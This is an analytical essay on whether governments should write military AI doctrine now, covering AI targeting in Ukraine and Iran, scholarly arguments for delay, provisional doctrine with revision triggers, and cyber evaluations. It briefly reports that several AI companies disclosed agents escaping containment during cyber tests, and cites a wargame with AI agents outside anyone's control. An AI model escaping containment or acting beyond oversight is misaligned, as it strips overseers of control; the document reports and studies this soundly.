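Trump was talking mostly about regulating companies, so his remarks bear only indirectly on military doctrine. A law that makes a company test its chatbot does not set rules for when a drone may fire. But he claimed that AI needs no control beyond a strong and smart president, and a president's judgment would be a poor substitute for doctrine. Officers cannot consult him about every strike, rivals cannot know what he would decide, and his successor may judge things differently.

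His government prefers to regulate after harm appears. Townhall reports that in August it persuaded the G20, the group of large economies that includes China and Russia, to adopt the non-binding Carolina Principles, which reserve new AI rules for novel and "demonstrated" harms. This approach is workable for consumer products, since a court can compensate the first victims and a regulator can then act. If the first demonstrated harm were an accidental battle between two navies, it might be much harder to contain.

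Trump softened his position in November, after the Democrats won the midterms and shortly before he met Xi in Shenzhen. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*, though he did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He called the risks manageable and said he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* also quotes him as claiming that China had no restrictions of its own. Outsiders cannot check whether this is true of the Chinese armed forces.

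The condition he attached is more useful than the change of tone. A limit that binds only the United States might help China catch up, but one that both countries observe need not change their relative positions. Trump's argument about the race therefore counts against limits that America adopts alone, and it is compatible with the understanding on human control that Bessent announced days later. Washington would still need to be able to tell whether Beijing was complying.

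### What AI has done in Ukraine and Iran

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence for learning by use. Ukraine builds thousands more drones than it has trained operators to fly them. In *The Latest Chapter in American Military Muddling* (Noema, August 2026), the defence analyst John Arquilla describes how its forces responded. One person now often guides several drones towards the battle and identifies targets, and AI takes over for the final attack. AI also completes the attack when Russian jamming cuts the radio link. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that the United States is still learning in this area.

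Arquilla credits the drones with helping to hold Russia's much larger forces to a slower daily advance than the British managed at the Somme in 1916. That comparison does not separate the effect of AI from that of ordinary drones, mines or artillery. The American directive of 2012 had anticipated the jamming problem. It would let a semi-autonomous drone finish an attack on a target that a person had chosen but forbid it to pick a new target, as ten Ukrainian drones reportedly did. Early doctrine had identified the right problem, but a country fighting for survival may accept a risk that officials in peacetime would not.

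The record from Iran is worse. American and Israeli aircraft began bombing on 28 February 2026, and Arquilla puts the average in the opening weeks at about 500 targets a day. The Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office describes as a platform that combines sensor data to detect objects, helped find the targets. Arquilla writes that a strike on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and killed 150 people, 120 of them children. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard facility. He reports that the AI had relied on data from before the school opened a decade earlier. People approved the strike, but nobody checked the latest satellite images. He adds that later strikes hit nearly two dozen more schools and ten hospitals.

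Arquilla blames the pressure for speed. At 500 targets a day, he calculates, each gets just under three minutes of attention. The air force's stated ambition of 1,000 an hour would leave less than four seconds each. These averages are for targets handled one at a time, whereas many teams can work at once and can study fixed targets long before a war. Even so, a person who approves strikes at such a rate is probably doing little more than agreeing with the software. Arquilla thinks people in that position tend to defer to it, and cites Israel's AI-assisted bombing of Gaza as another case.

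Arquilla's larger argument is that AI cannot make strategic bombing work, meaning the use of air power against an enemy's homeland to make its government give in. Bombing alone did not bring victory in Korea or Vietnam, and he says it did not make Iran submit. The best reply is that if strategic bombing has failed for 75 years, with and without computers, its failure in Iran is stronger evidence against the strategy than against AI. Old data can also lead to deaths without AI, as it did in 1999, when American planners using outdated maps bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. And Arquilla praises AI in support of troops on the battlefield. He cites a 2019 wargame at Fort Benning in which a small force whose reconnaissance was run by AI beat a much larger one, and he finds AI valuable for maintenance, supply and cyber defence. An advocate of quick adoption could accept nearly all of his essay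 and conclude that AI is useful but the air force used it for the wrong purpose.

That reply defends AI better than it defends the Pentagon's preference for using AI first and writing doctrine later. An air force doctrine note from 2025 had already warned that inaccurate data could lead AI systems to wrong decisions. If Arquilla's account of the school is right, the air force could have addressed that danger in peacetime by requiring someone to compare the target file with a recent photograph before approving a strike. Advocates of quick adoption can fairly answer that a general warning in a doctrine note did not save anyone, and that staffs often don't learn which checks they need until they are under the strain of real operations.

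Militaries also learn some lessons from use much faster than others. A Ukrainian crew can often see within minutes whether its drone hit the target, and adjust before the next flight, but it can take weeks of bombing to find out that a government will not give in. American forces have no experience of using AI in a crisis with China, and they could not learn from a thousand successful drone flights over Ukraine how Beijing would react if one of their drones attacked the wrong ship in the Taiwan Strait.

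## The case for waiting until the effects are clearer

Critics of early doctrine think that a government with no experience of AI in a crisis with China should not commit itself in writing to a view of how such a crisis would go. Between them, scholars make four arguments for waiting. AI has too many uses for one doctrine to cover, and its effects in war depend more on the organisations that use it than on the software. Early choices are hard to undo, and a doctrine based on fear of certain weapons can encourage rivals to build them. Most of these scholars want to delay only some kinds of doctrine.

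### One technology with many military uses

In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who worked on emerging capabilities at Biden's Pentagon, discusses AI as a general-purpose technology that affects national power directly and indirectly. Erica Lonergan of Columbia University applies his idea to deterrence in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), a brief for Penn's Perry World House. She writes that AI is more like electricity than nuclear weapons because armed forces build it into other capabilities. Governments have doctrines for radar and for attacks on power stations, but not for electricity itself.

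Lonergan divides current and near-term military uses of AI into intelligence analysis, decision support, weapons and cyber operations. Each affects deterrence differently. Better analysis could prevent some of the misjudgements that start wars, provided the data are reliable. Giving an AI agent authority to retaliate might make a threat more believable. But it could also weaken the assurance that goes with the threat, because a rival might doubt that anyone could call the agent off.

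Experts disagree about whether some uses of AI would make war more or less likely. Many strategists fear that AI will find hidden missile launchers and make a first strike tempting. Edward Geist, whom Lonergan cites, argues that AI may do more to help militaries deceive their enemies, which would leave an attacker unsure where the launchers are. A government that based its doctrine on the first prediction might put its missiles on higher alert so that it could fire them before losing them. If Geist is right, the launchers would have stayed hard to find, and the higher alert would only have made an accidental war more likely.

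This is a convincing objection to any single threat or promise about "military AI", but it does not rule out doctrine on particular uses. Lonergan herself thinks states may be able to deter specific uses in specific situations. The comparison with electricity also allows for some general rules, since wiring codes apply to both hospitals and factories. A requirement to test AI systems or name a responsible officer could apply just as widely. A rival would learn little from such rules about how a state would fight.

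### Why good models may disappoint in war

Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology at Georgia Tech, argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that commercial success is a poor guide to what AI will do for armed forces. He breaks a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Today's AI mainly automates prediction, which includes filling in missing information, such as the identity of an object in a photograph. A program can forecast the chance of rain, but deciding whether to carry an umbrella also takes judgement about how much getting wet matters. As prediction becomes easier, good data and sound judgement become more valuable.

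Companies can often supply AI with good data and clear goals, because they work under settled laws and shared technical standards and repeat similar transactions many times. A ride-hailing firm can automate its routes and bills because it has records of many earlier trips. Wars, by contrast, are rare, enemies change their behaviour on purpose, and officers and politicians disagree about what they are trying to achieve. If AI speeds up the fighting, conditions will change faster and its training data will go out of date sooner.

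Lindsay's main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's project to shoot down ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could write reliable enough software for it. Programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy warheads and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of the attack, and they could never test the system under realistic conditions. Parnas observed that military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Programmers flew to navy ships by helicopter, and computer trucks in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls, but a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

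If Lindsay is right, a government can't predict AI's military effects from how capable the models are. Two armies could use the same model and get very different results because only one had current maps and staff who were free to correct the software. Lindsay also expects enemies to adapt by corrupting the data or moving the fighting to places and targets the AI wasn't trained on. They might also attack civilians or prolong the war, because an army that loses only robots reveals little about how much its country is willing to suffer. A doctrine that assumed quick, automated victories would prepare forces badly for such a war.

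Events since then partly support Lindsay. In Arquilla's account of the American strike on an Iranian school, the AI relied on decade-old data and nobody checked a recent image. But Lindsay also joked that war at machine speed would always be ten years away, and *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) reports that AI has reached a tipping point and is spreading widely through military and intelligence work. Lindsay had allowed that AI could succeed at well-defined tasks, and the last seconds of a Ukrainian drone's attack probably qualify. His argument has therefore held up better as an explanation of where AI succeeds than as a forecast that little would change.

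The argument also gives armed forces a reason to write some doctrine early. Lindsay notes that doctrine divides complicated operations into standard steps, and that this regularity helps generate the data AI needs. If an army waits to see what AI can do before it standardises how its units record targets, its AI may never work well enough for the army to find out.

### How budgets and statutes harden early choices

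In *Four AI Policy Choices Policymakers Can't Afford to Get Wrong* (2025), Morgan Plummer, a former Pentagon official at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, discusses the problem of lock-in. He quotes the air force strategist John Boyd's warning that "what is doctrine on day one becomes dogma forever after". Plummer wrote this as Congress was finishing its annual defence authorisation act. Annett and Giordano report that the House and Senate committee versions directed the Pentagon to integrate commercial AI, develop governance frameworks and set up teams to oversee its models. Plummer worried that lawmakers would settle basic questions through such provisions without debating them.

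One of his questions is who should define "trustworthy" AI. He expects three groups to give different answers:

- Technical officials would stress security against tampering, such as an enemy corrupting the data, and would spend heavily on testing.
- The people who operate the systems would ask whether they were willing to use them, and would want good interfaces and reliability in battle.
- Policy officials and lawyers would want AI that people can explain and control and that works with allies' systems.

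Suppose Congress gives the technical officials the task and money for a test centre. They write standards against tampering, contractors hire staff to meet those standards, and the services buy the systems that pass. Three years later, pilots complain that a very secure system displays its warnings too late to be useful. Fixing it would mean refitting aircraft and taking money from the test centre, whose staff, contractors and local members of Congress would all defend its budget. Security would have taken priority over usability because of which office received the first budget, even though nobody had decided that it should.

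Plummer overstates his case in claiming that one year's act will set military AI policy for the next quarter-century. Congress passes a defence act every year and can amend the last one, and Trump has already replaced Biden's AI memorandum. But a programme is harder to cancel than a memorandum once it has buildings, contracts and jobs that people will defend. Lock-in is therefore a better argument against early spending and detailed statutes than against an early statement of limits, especially if the statement includes a revision date.

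### Fears that produce the race

A week after Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published their proposal for mutual sabotage (MAIM), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht objected to its premise in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. By securitisation he means moving decisions about AI from civilian and commercial bodies to national security ones. He argued that people who called this inevitable were helping to make it happen, and that many of them had something to gain. An established AI company could use its government ties to keep out new competitors. Safety advocates might find Republicans more willing to control a strategic weapon than to regulate a commercial product. Other groups would then start talking about security to avoid being left out, and money and policy would follow.

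Rival states can spur each other on in a similar way. Zachary Davis of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (2019) that even the perception of an advantage in striking first could lead to miscalculation and an arms race. In 2018, for example, Vladimir Putin justified new Russian weapons as a way to preserve Russia's ability to retaliate despite American missile defences. If Washington adopted a doctrine that described superintelligence as a route to permanent dominance, Chinese planners would have a similar reason to speed up their own AI programme. American officials could then cite that programme as proof that their doctrine had been right.

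Leicht thinks securitisation would be very hard to reverse once information had become secret and the Pentagon had a budget to protect. He also expects it to weaken democratic oversight and make racing more dangerous by turning commercial competition into military competition.

Some of Leicht's evidence is out of date. In March 2025 he could point out that military AI contracts were a tiny part of the defence budget, and that Trump had presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, almost entirely in civilian terms. Ten months later Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force. Leicht had warned of such a change, but it might have come anyway if AI's military value was as great as the people he criticised believed, and we can't tell from the order of events which explanation is right.

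The danger also depends on what a doctrine covers. When Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear decisions, they did not advertise a new weapon or give anyone a reason to build one. But a state that publicly threatens to sabotage data centres signals to rivals that those data centres may determine which state dominates.

### The view of AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give a broader reason to distrust doctrine about superintelligence. They expect AI to become very capable but to change society gradually, because organisations need time to build products around it and alter how they work. They have also argued, according to a Berkman Klein Center (2025) summary, that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold. If so, a government that planned to respond when a rival reached AGI would not know when to act.

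They want governments to reject nonproliferation and invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They fear that confining advanced AI to a few trusted hands would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed when the controls failed. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* notes that Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, moved partway towards their view when he and Selina Xu argued that people should stop obsessing over AGI.

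However, Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. To explain why countries need not race to deploy civilian AI carelessly, they point out that states raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, since a country with unsafe reactors mainly harms itself. Military AI is more like the weapons than the power stations, so their most reassuring argument doesn't apply to it.

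They restated their position in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal and concluded that its dangers are not. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, and that the transition will not be smooth by default. But they still demanded strong justification for measures that:

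- restrict activity because of harms that people only anticipate;
- put the burden on AI companies instead of on those who misuse their products;
- bypass normal lawmaking.

They also argued that restrictions give governments little time, because adversaries can match the leading models within months. Governments should use that time to protect hospitals, power grids and small public agencies. Like Danzig's advice to repair software now, this is early preparation for a range of outcomes, and it doesn't require waiting until the effects are clearer.

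The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that some of their policy conclusions may be correct, but denies that gradual effects would make AI similar to earlier inventions. Events in 2026 also tested Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that summer that their AI agents had escaped containment during tests of their cyber skills. The companies learned of the problem through testing, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have hoped, but the tests themselves had become dangerous.

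### What each author would delay

None of these authors opposes early doctrine of every kind.

| Author | What they doubt or would postpone | What they support or accept now |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz | Treating AI as a single weapon | International limits on military use |
| Lonergan | Deterring the development of superintelligence | Deterring specific military uses |
| Lindsay | Security policy based on superintelligence | Military AI, with staff free to correct it |
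| Plummer | Statutes and budgets that settle undebated questions | Open debate, followed by decisions |
| Leicht | A rapid move of AI into national security | Civilian rules and limited military use |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Nonproliferation | Resilience, with no position on military AI |

Leicht comes closest to opposing early strategic doctrine as such, because he wants to keep most decisions about AI out of the security agencies for longer. Horowitz is further from that position than his comparison of AI to electricity might suggest. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, he warned in February 2026 of a widening gap between talks on limits and the speed of military adoption, after China, Russia, the United States and other powers had refused to sign a joint declaration. His article *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (2026) presents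 middle powers with a choice between leading the discussion and accepting a future without guardrails.

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Lindsay disputes forecasts of superintelligence and puts the chance of AGI appearing by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. He criticises Kissinger's last book, *Genesis*, for predicting both that leaders will be unable to trust their best intelligence and that machines will kill with little uncertainty. Contradictory predictions like these can be used to justify almost any policy. He thinks the real dangers come from "normal organizations and politics". For example, a government might start a long war because it expects too much of its AI.

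That warning is useful whether or not AGI arrives. Lindsay's near-zero estimate is harder to defend, because it rests largely on the claim that computers don't care about anything and so lack human judgement. But an AI system doesn't need to care about a power grid to find a flaw in the software that runs it. A government could accept everything he writes about military organisations and still want a plan in case he is wrong about superintelligence.

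### When commanders and suppliers fill the gap

The main reply to all four arguments is that a government can't keep its options open just by not writing doctrine. If it deploys AI without rules, the habits of commanders and suppliers will become the rules. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) warns that the opportunity to govern military AI is closing as armed forces integrate it and institutions become attached to it. The risk of lock-in is therefore also a reason not to delay. Plummer accepts this point, warning that the questions policymakers avoid today will limit their choices later.

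Commanders can create a rule without noticing. If staffs spend several weeks approving strikes as fast as they did during the bombing of Iran, they may come to regard brief checks as normal and train newcomers to work that way. Planners may then hire only as many analysts as brief checks require. A minister who later wanted longer checks would need more analysts as well as a new order.

Suppliers have influence because the US government is, as Plummer puts it, a "taker" and not a "maker" of the most advanced AI. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial intelligence*, private firms create most military AI and armed forces then adapt it. A programmer who sets how confident the software must be before it marks a building as a target is making a decision that would normally belong in military doctrine on the use of weapons. Firms also have reasons to promote products that aren't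 ready. The Brennan Center reports that autonomous drones from American start-ups were error-prone and hard to repair in Ukraine, and failed against fairly basic jamming.

Customer and supplier may also disagree. According to CNAS (2026), the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the company's restrictions, which the Pentagon thought would prevent it from staying ahead of competitors. Either side might have the better argument, but a contract negotiation is a bad way to settle the matter, because the result would bind only one supplier and Chinese planners would learn little from it about how American forces will behave.

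The reply is strong for any system that forces already use. A government that wanted to wait would have to delay deploying the systems as well as writing the doctrine, and none of these authors proposes that. Delaying deployment would also be risky, since The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that Beijing is deploying autonomous drones quickly and writing swarms into its military doctrine.

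The case for waiting is strongest for threats about capabilities that nobody yet has, such as superintelligence. The objection that military habits will harden while a government thinks is much weaker here, because no air force or navy has a daily routine for responding to a rival's superintelligence. A mistaken public threat, however, could frighten a rival at once.

The GAO's survey of Pentagon AI projects showed that written rules don't automatically replace habits. But the auditors could identify the gap between the projects and the department's tenets only because the Pentagon had written those tenets down.

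## The case for a provisional doctrine that is revised on set terms

A government could write doctrine now for the AI its forces already use and announce when it will reconsider that doctrine. Supporters of a provisional doctrine accept that habits will become entrenched without rules, and that nobody yet knows enough to write rules that will last. Whether this approach is better than adopting a fixed doctrine now or waiting depends mostly on how hard it is to change a doctrine once others rely on it.

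### Planning for more than one future

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, recall how events upset the plans of three presidents. George W. Bush meant to reduce American commitments abroad before the attacks of September 11. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions drew him back. Joe Biden wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow before Russia invaded Ukraine. Officials could foresee many of the underlying trends but mostly failed to plan for their worst possible outcomes. Chorev and Predd admit that nobody can know AI's exact path or how it will transform national security. They want leaders who expect much from AI, and those who expect little, to take practical steps now and be ready to adapt their plans.

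Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave a US Senate subcommittee a list of what such planning should cover. Mitre, who works with Predd at the think tank RAND, warned that AGI might:

- produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to strike back;
- shift the balance of power gradually, for example by favouring forces that hide over forces that search;
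- teach people without expertise to make dangerous weapons;
- act as an independent power that nobody controls;
- cause instability, because states might fight over AGI before anyone has it.

A doctrine that dealt with one of these problems could make another worse. A government worried only about wonder weapons would try to build AGI first, but its haste would add to the instability. Mitre suggested using the list to judge the National Defense Strategy that the Pentagon was then preparing. Officials could use it to find a danger they had overlooked, but not to decide how much of one danger to accept to reduce another. In a video published with the testimony, Mitre proposed that the government learn what AI can do, let military users experiment with it, and plan for contingencies such as a Chinese breakthrough.

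RAND researchers Mitre and Predd call AGI an "unknown, potentially unknowable threshold" in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. They plan for it anyway, because a government that assumed AGI was impossible would have no ideas ready if it arrived.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, doubt that the US government can deal with AGI mainly by making policy beforehand. They think policy is more likely to develop through crises, so they study what officials would need during one. In a two-hour exercise, run four times, participants played the president's senior security advisers during a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in game time, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. Until then, the players had favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They wanted faster ways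 to analyse AI systems, backups for critical infrastructure and a detailed response plan, and they thought the United States had not done the thinking needed for one.

Four discussions can show what people ask for under pressure, but not whether those measures would work. Still, the players' requests suggest that a state can write part of its doctrine without knowing who will attack it. It could decide in advance who may disconnect a network, what to tell allies and whom to call in Beijing. The scenario also looks less remote since the AI companies disclosed escaped agents in the summer of 2026.

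### Deciding what to commit to early

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a former builder of AI systems for the US government, offer a method for separating early commitments from later ones. They ask whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard for rivals to copy, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI or concentrating on using and copying what exists. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

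Officials would pick the world they think most likely and check that each policy makes sense there. They would then test it against the other worlds, especially the most dangerous ones, to see whether it still works, whether they could reverse it, and how much harm it would do if they had guessed wrong. Export controls on chips show why this is useful. Sullivan and Feldman would tighten the controls as far as officials can enforce them if superintelligence is achievable, breakthroughs are hard to copy and China is racing. But if AI levels off and copying is easy, the same controls would bring less benefit and might in extreme cases hurt American firms competing for foreign customers.

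Sullivan and Feldman write mainly about industry and foreign policy, but their test also works for military doctrine. Human control over nuclear use is worth having in all eight worlds, because a false alarm is dangerous whether or not AI keeps improving. The same goes for rules on investigating AI accidents. A threat to sabotage a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence is much less robust, because it matters most in the two worlds where superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy. In the four worlds without superintelligence, the threat would alarm the rival without protecting anyone.

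Resilience passes the test more easily than most measures. Frelinger and Mueller recommend it whatever course AI takes, because it keeps long-term options open, and Jackson argues that it is worthwhile in both good and bad futures. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* asks which "no regret" investments would benefit societies even if a new danger never appears. "No regret" is a slight overstatement, since money spent on backup communications can't be spent on ships. But a government would probably regret that spending less than it would regret making a public threat it had no reason to make.

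### An invented example of the costs

A simple calculation shows when a provisional doctrine is the best choice. The numbers here are invented and the units are arbitrary. Suppose AI's effects on security will turn out to be large with probability *p*, and modest otherwise. A government has three choices:

- **A firm early doctrine** costs 0 if the effects are large, because the state prepared for them, and 6 if they are modest, because it bought and threatened too much.
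- **Waiting** costs 10 if the effects are large, because the state was unprepared, and 0 if they are modest.
- **A provisional doctrine** costs 2 either way, for the work of writing it and later correcting it.

The expected loss from each choice is its loss in each case, multiplied by the probability of that case and added up. This is 6 × (1 − *p*) for the firm doctrine, 10 × *p* for waiting and 2 for the provisional doctrine.

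| Probability of large effects (*p*) | Firm doctrine | Waiting | Provisional doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

Waiting is best when 10 × *p* is less than 2, which means *p* is below 0.2. The firm doctrine is best when 6 × (1 − *p*) is less than 2, which means *p* is above about 0.67. Between those values, the provisional doctrine is best. One official who puts the probability at 0.3 and another who puts it at 0.6 could therefore agree on the provisional doctrine, which is useful when experts disagree as much as they do about AI.

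The advantage shrinks as the cost of revision rises. If the provisional doctrine costs *c* instead of 2, it is best only when *p* is between *c*/10 and 1 − *c*/6. At a cost of 3, that range is 0.3 to 0.5. At 3.75, the range shrinks to a single point, *p* = 0.375, where waiting and the firm doctrine also have an expected cost of 3.75. At any other probability, one of them has a lower expected cost. Above 3.75, the provisional doctrine is never the best choice.

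The example also assumes that the government notices when it should revise. Suppose that, if the effects are large, it has a one in four chance of missing the signs and ending up as badly off as if it had waited. The provisional doctrine's average loss is then 4 if the effects are large and still 2 if they are modest. It is now the best choice only when the probability of large effects is between 0.25 and 0.5, so poor triggers remove much of the range in which it was best.

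Treating *p* as fixed is another simplification. Sullivan and Feldman note that American decisions can affect which future occurs, at least at the margins, because China's choice to race depends partly on how it judges the pace of AI. A doctrine that frightened China could make large effects more likely.

### What makes revision expensive

Rewriting a doctrine takes very little work, but most of the burden of a revision falls on those who acted on the earlier version, beginning with allies. Suppose Washington told Tokyo and Seoul that no American drone would attack without a person's approval, and both governments adopted the same rule and defended it in parliament. If Washington dropped the rule eighteen months later, Japanese and South Korean ministers would have to drop it too or have their forces operate beside American forces under different rules. They would probably be slower to adopt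 the next version.

Contracts make revision harder still, because equipment lasts longer than doctrine. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) give examples from the nuclear forces that their laboratory at Los Alamos supports. Builders formally began the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. Even a modest change to a warhead typically takes a decade, so a government that revised its doctrine every two years could change it five times before engineers had altered the warhead once. The Pentagon's plan to build AI systems from replaceable parts would help with software, but it would not solve this problem for hardware such as submarines.

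Generous and colleagues suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that no single AI breakthrough could disarm the United States. They concede that this could set off a destabilising arms race. Supporters of provisional doctrine should take that risk seriously, because options that the United States keeps open as a precaution may look to China like several new weapons programmes. China would respond with its own budgets and contracts, and it would not cancel them because American officials later revised the doctrine.

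Threats are the hardest part of a doctrine to revise, because softening one can look like weakness, although scholars disagree about how much this matters. The political scientist Daryl Press studied crises from the 1930s to the Cuban missile crisis in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), and concluded that leaders judged a threat by the power and interests behind it at the time, more than by whether the other side had kept its word before. If he is right, officials overestimate how much revising a threat damages their credibility. But the leaders he studied could estimate how many divisions or missiles their opponents had. A government that cannot measure a rival's AI may have to rely more on what the rival has said and done.

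A state might find it easier to drop a threat that has an expiry date, because letting it lapse on schedule looks less like a retreat than withdrawing it during a crisis. But its rival would also know how long to wait. If Washington's threat to sabotage a bid for superintelligence expired in December 2028, a Chinese laboratory could put off its most provocative work until January.

The penalty for revising a doctrine varies with its content, so the calculation can't use a single value. The penalty may be well under 2 for a checklist that drone crews use and well over 3.75 for a public threat. A government could sensibly adopt the checklist provisionally without making the threat.

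### Policies that came with a date or a way out

Policies with review clauses suggest that revision causes little trouble when officials leave alone the parts that others rely on. Pentagon rules call for the department to reissue, update or cancel a directive within ten years. The department reissued its directive on autonomous weapons about two months after the ten-year mark. The revision caused little trouble, but officials had kept the phrase about human judgement that American diplomats relied on. AI had also changed a great deal before the revision.

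Events may also make a scheduled review out of date on the day it appears. The Pentagon published its four-yearly defence review on 30 September 2001, but staff had largely finished it before the attacks on New York and Washington on 11 September. Chorev and Predd's point about the Bush administration applies even to a government that reviewed its plans on time.

In 2010 the Obama administration promised not to use nuclear weapons against states that had none and were keeping to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it reserved the right to adjust the promise if the threat from biological weapons grew. In 2018 the Trump administration kept the promise but widened the reservation to cover other non-nuclear technologies that could be used for a strategic attack. Neither administration withdrew the promise, so the reservation preserved some freedom with little visible downside. But it did not state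 how serious the threat would have to become, which left other governments unable to tell when the promise might change. A similarly vague reservation in an AI doctrine would be easy to write but would give a rival very little reassurance.

The 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences is a harder test of revision on set terms, even though a treaty is not doctrine. The two governments agreed to review it together every five years, and either could leave on six months' notice. George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States withdrew the following June. The next day Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an agreement to cut long-range nuclear weapons. The American withdrawal was lawful because it followed the agreed procedure, but Russia still reacted to it.

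Review clauses also cannot bind a new government, as Trump showed when he scrapped Biden's AI memorandum and the risk framework that Sullivan had promised to keep updating.

These cases count against the claim that a state can revise any part of its doctrine with little downside as long as it gives notice. They fit better with the narrower claim that a state can revise its internal rules with little downside. None of them involved a public threat about AI, so the downside of revising such a threat remains a matter of judgement.

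### What a usable trigger would look like

AGI would make a poor trigger for revising the doctrine, because officials could not tell when a rival had reached it. Sullivan and Feldman suggest signals that intelligence agencies can track without waiting for AGI: how fast the most advanced AI is progressing, how quickly others copy it, and how Chinese investment is changing. These would help officials judge which scenario they are in, but a trigger also needs a set level at which someone has to act.

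The examples below are illustrations, not any government's policy. Each links a kind of evidence to the part of doctrine that officials would reopen.

| Evidence | Event that triggers a review | What officials would reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Test | An AI system breaks into a defended test network without help, a task that takes skilled people weeks | Who may authorise AI cyber operations |
| Combat | Investigators find that targeting software contributed to a strike on a school or hospital | The checks required before a strike |
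| Behaviour of states | A rival puts nuclear forces on higher alert and cites AI as the reason | Assurances to that rival |
| Calendar | Eighteen months pass without a review | The whole doctrine |

A state should be able to observe the event that triggers a revision without its rival's cooperation. The trigger's wording should not depend on facts that will be missing at the time. In the RAND exercise, the players did not know who was responsible during the first week, so "a Chinese AI attack" would have been useless as a trigger then, while "a cyberattack that cuts power to a major city" would have worked immediately. Officials should include signs of rivals' beliefs as well as their capabilities, since Mitre warned that perceptions of AGI could become as important as the technology.

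In most cases a trigger should require a review within a fixed time and leave the outcome open. If changes were automatic, a state might have to alter a promise to another state because of a single misleading test. Employment rules can be stricter. For example, an air force might suspend an automatic targeting function as soon as investigators suspect it contributed to a fatal error, and restore it after they find the cause.

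Triggers should also be able to loosen rules as well as tighten them. If three years of tests and combat show that a danger is smaller than people feared, officials should have to consider relaxing the rules that it justified. Otherwise each alarm would add a restriction that is never removed, which would confirm the suspicion of those who prefer to adopt AI quickly.

If a government publishes the triggers for a review of its doctrine, a rival is less likely to mistake the review for preparation for war, but it might keep its activities just below the published level. The government could publish the review dates and the general kinds of event that would trigger a review, and keep the exact levels secret. It would then need someone outside the armed forces to check that it was following its own terms. CNAS (2025) recommends contingency plans that would let the US government act faster on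 AI risks, along with regular reports to Congress. Those reports would be a good place for that check.

The doctrine also needs a rule for missed deadlines, since the Pentagon may already have missed the one Trump set for its weapons directive. Limits on use should stay in force until someone replaces them, because a promise of human control over nuclear weapons should not disappear when an office falls behind. Permission to use a new system should expire if the review is late, which would give the commanders who want the system a reason to make sure the review happens.

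## Can the security effects be known early enough?

A government that plans to revise its doctrine when evidence arrives needs the evidence early enough to act on it. Engineers can find out within days whether an AI model can break into a particular computer network, but they can't test whether a rival that knows about the model will become more cautious or more aggressive. Responses also take very different amounts of time. An administrator can repair a software flaw in hours, while a navy needs more than a decade to build a new class of submarine.

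### What cyber tests have shown

The public has better test results for cyberattack than for most other military uses of AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker who already has access must complete 32 steps to take full control, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16.

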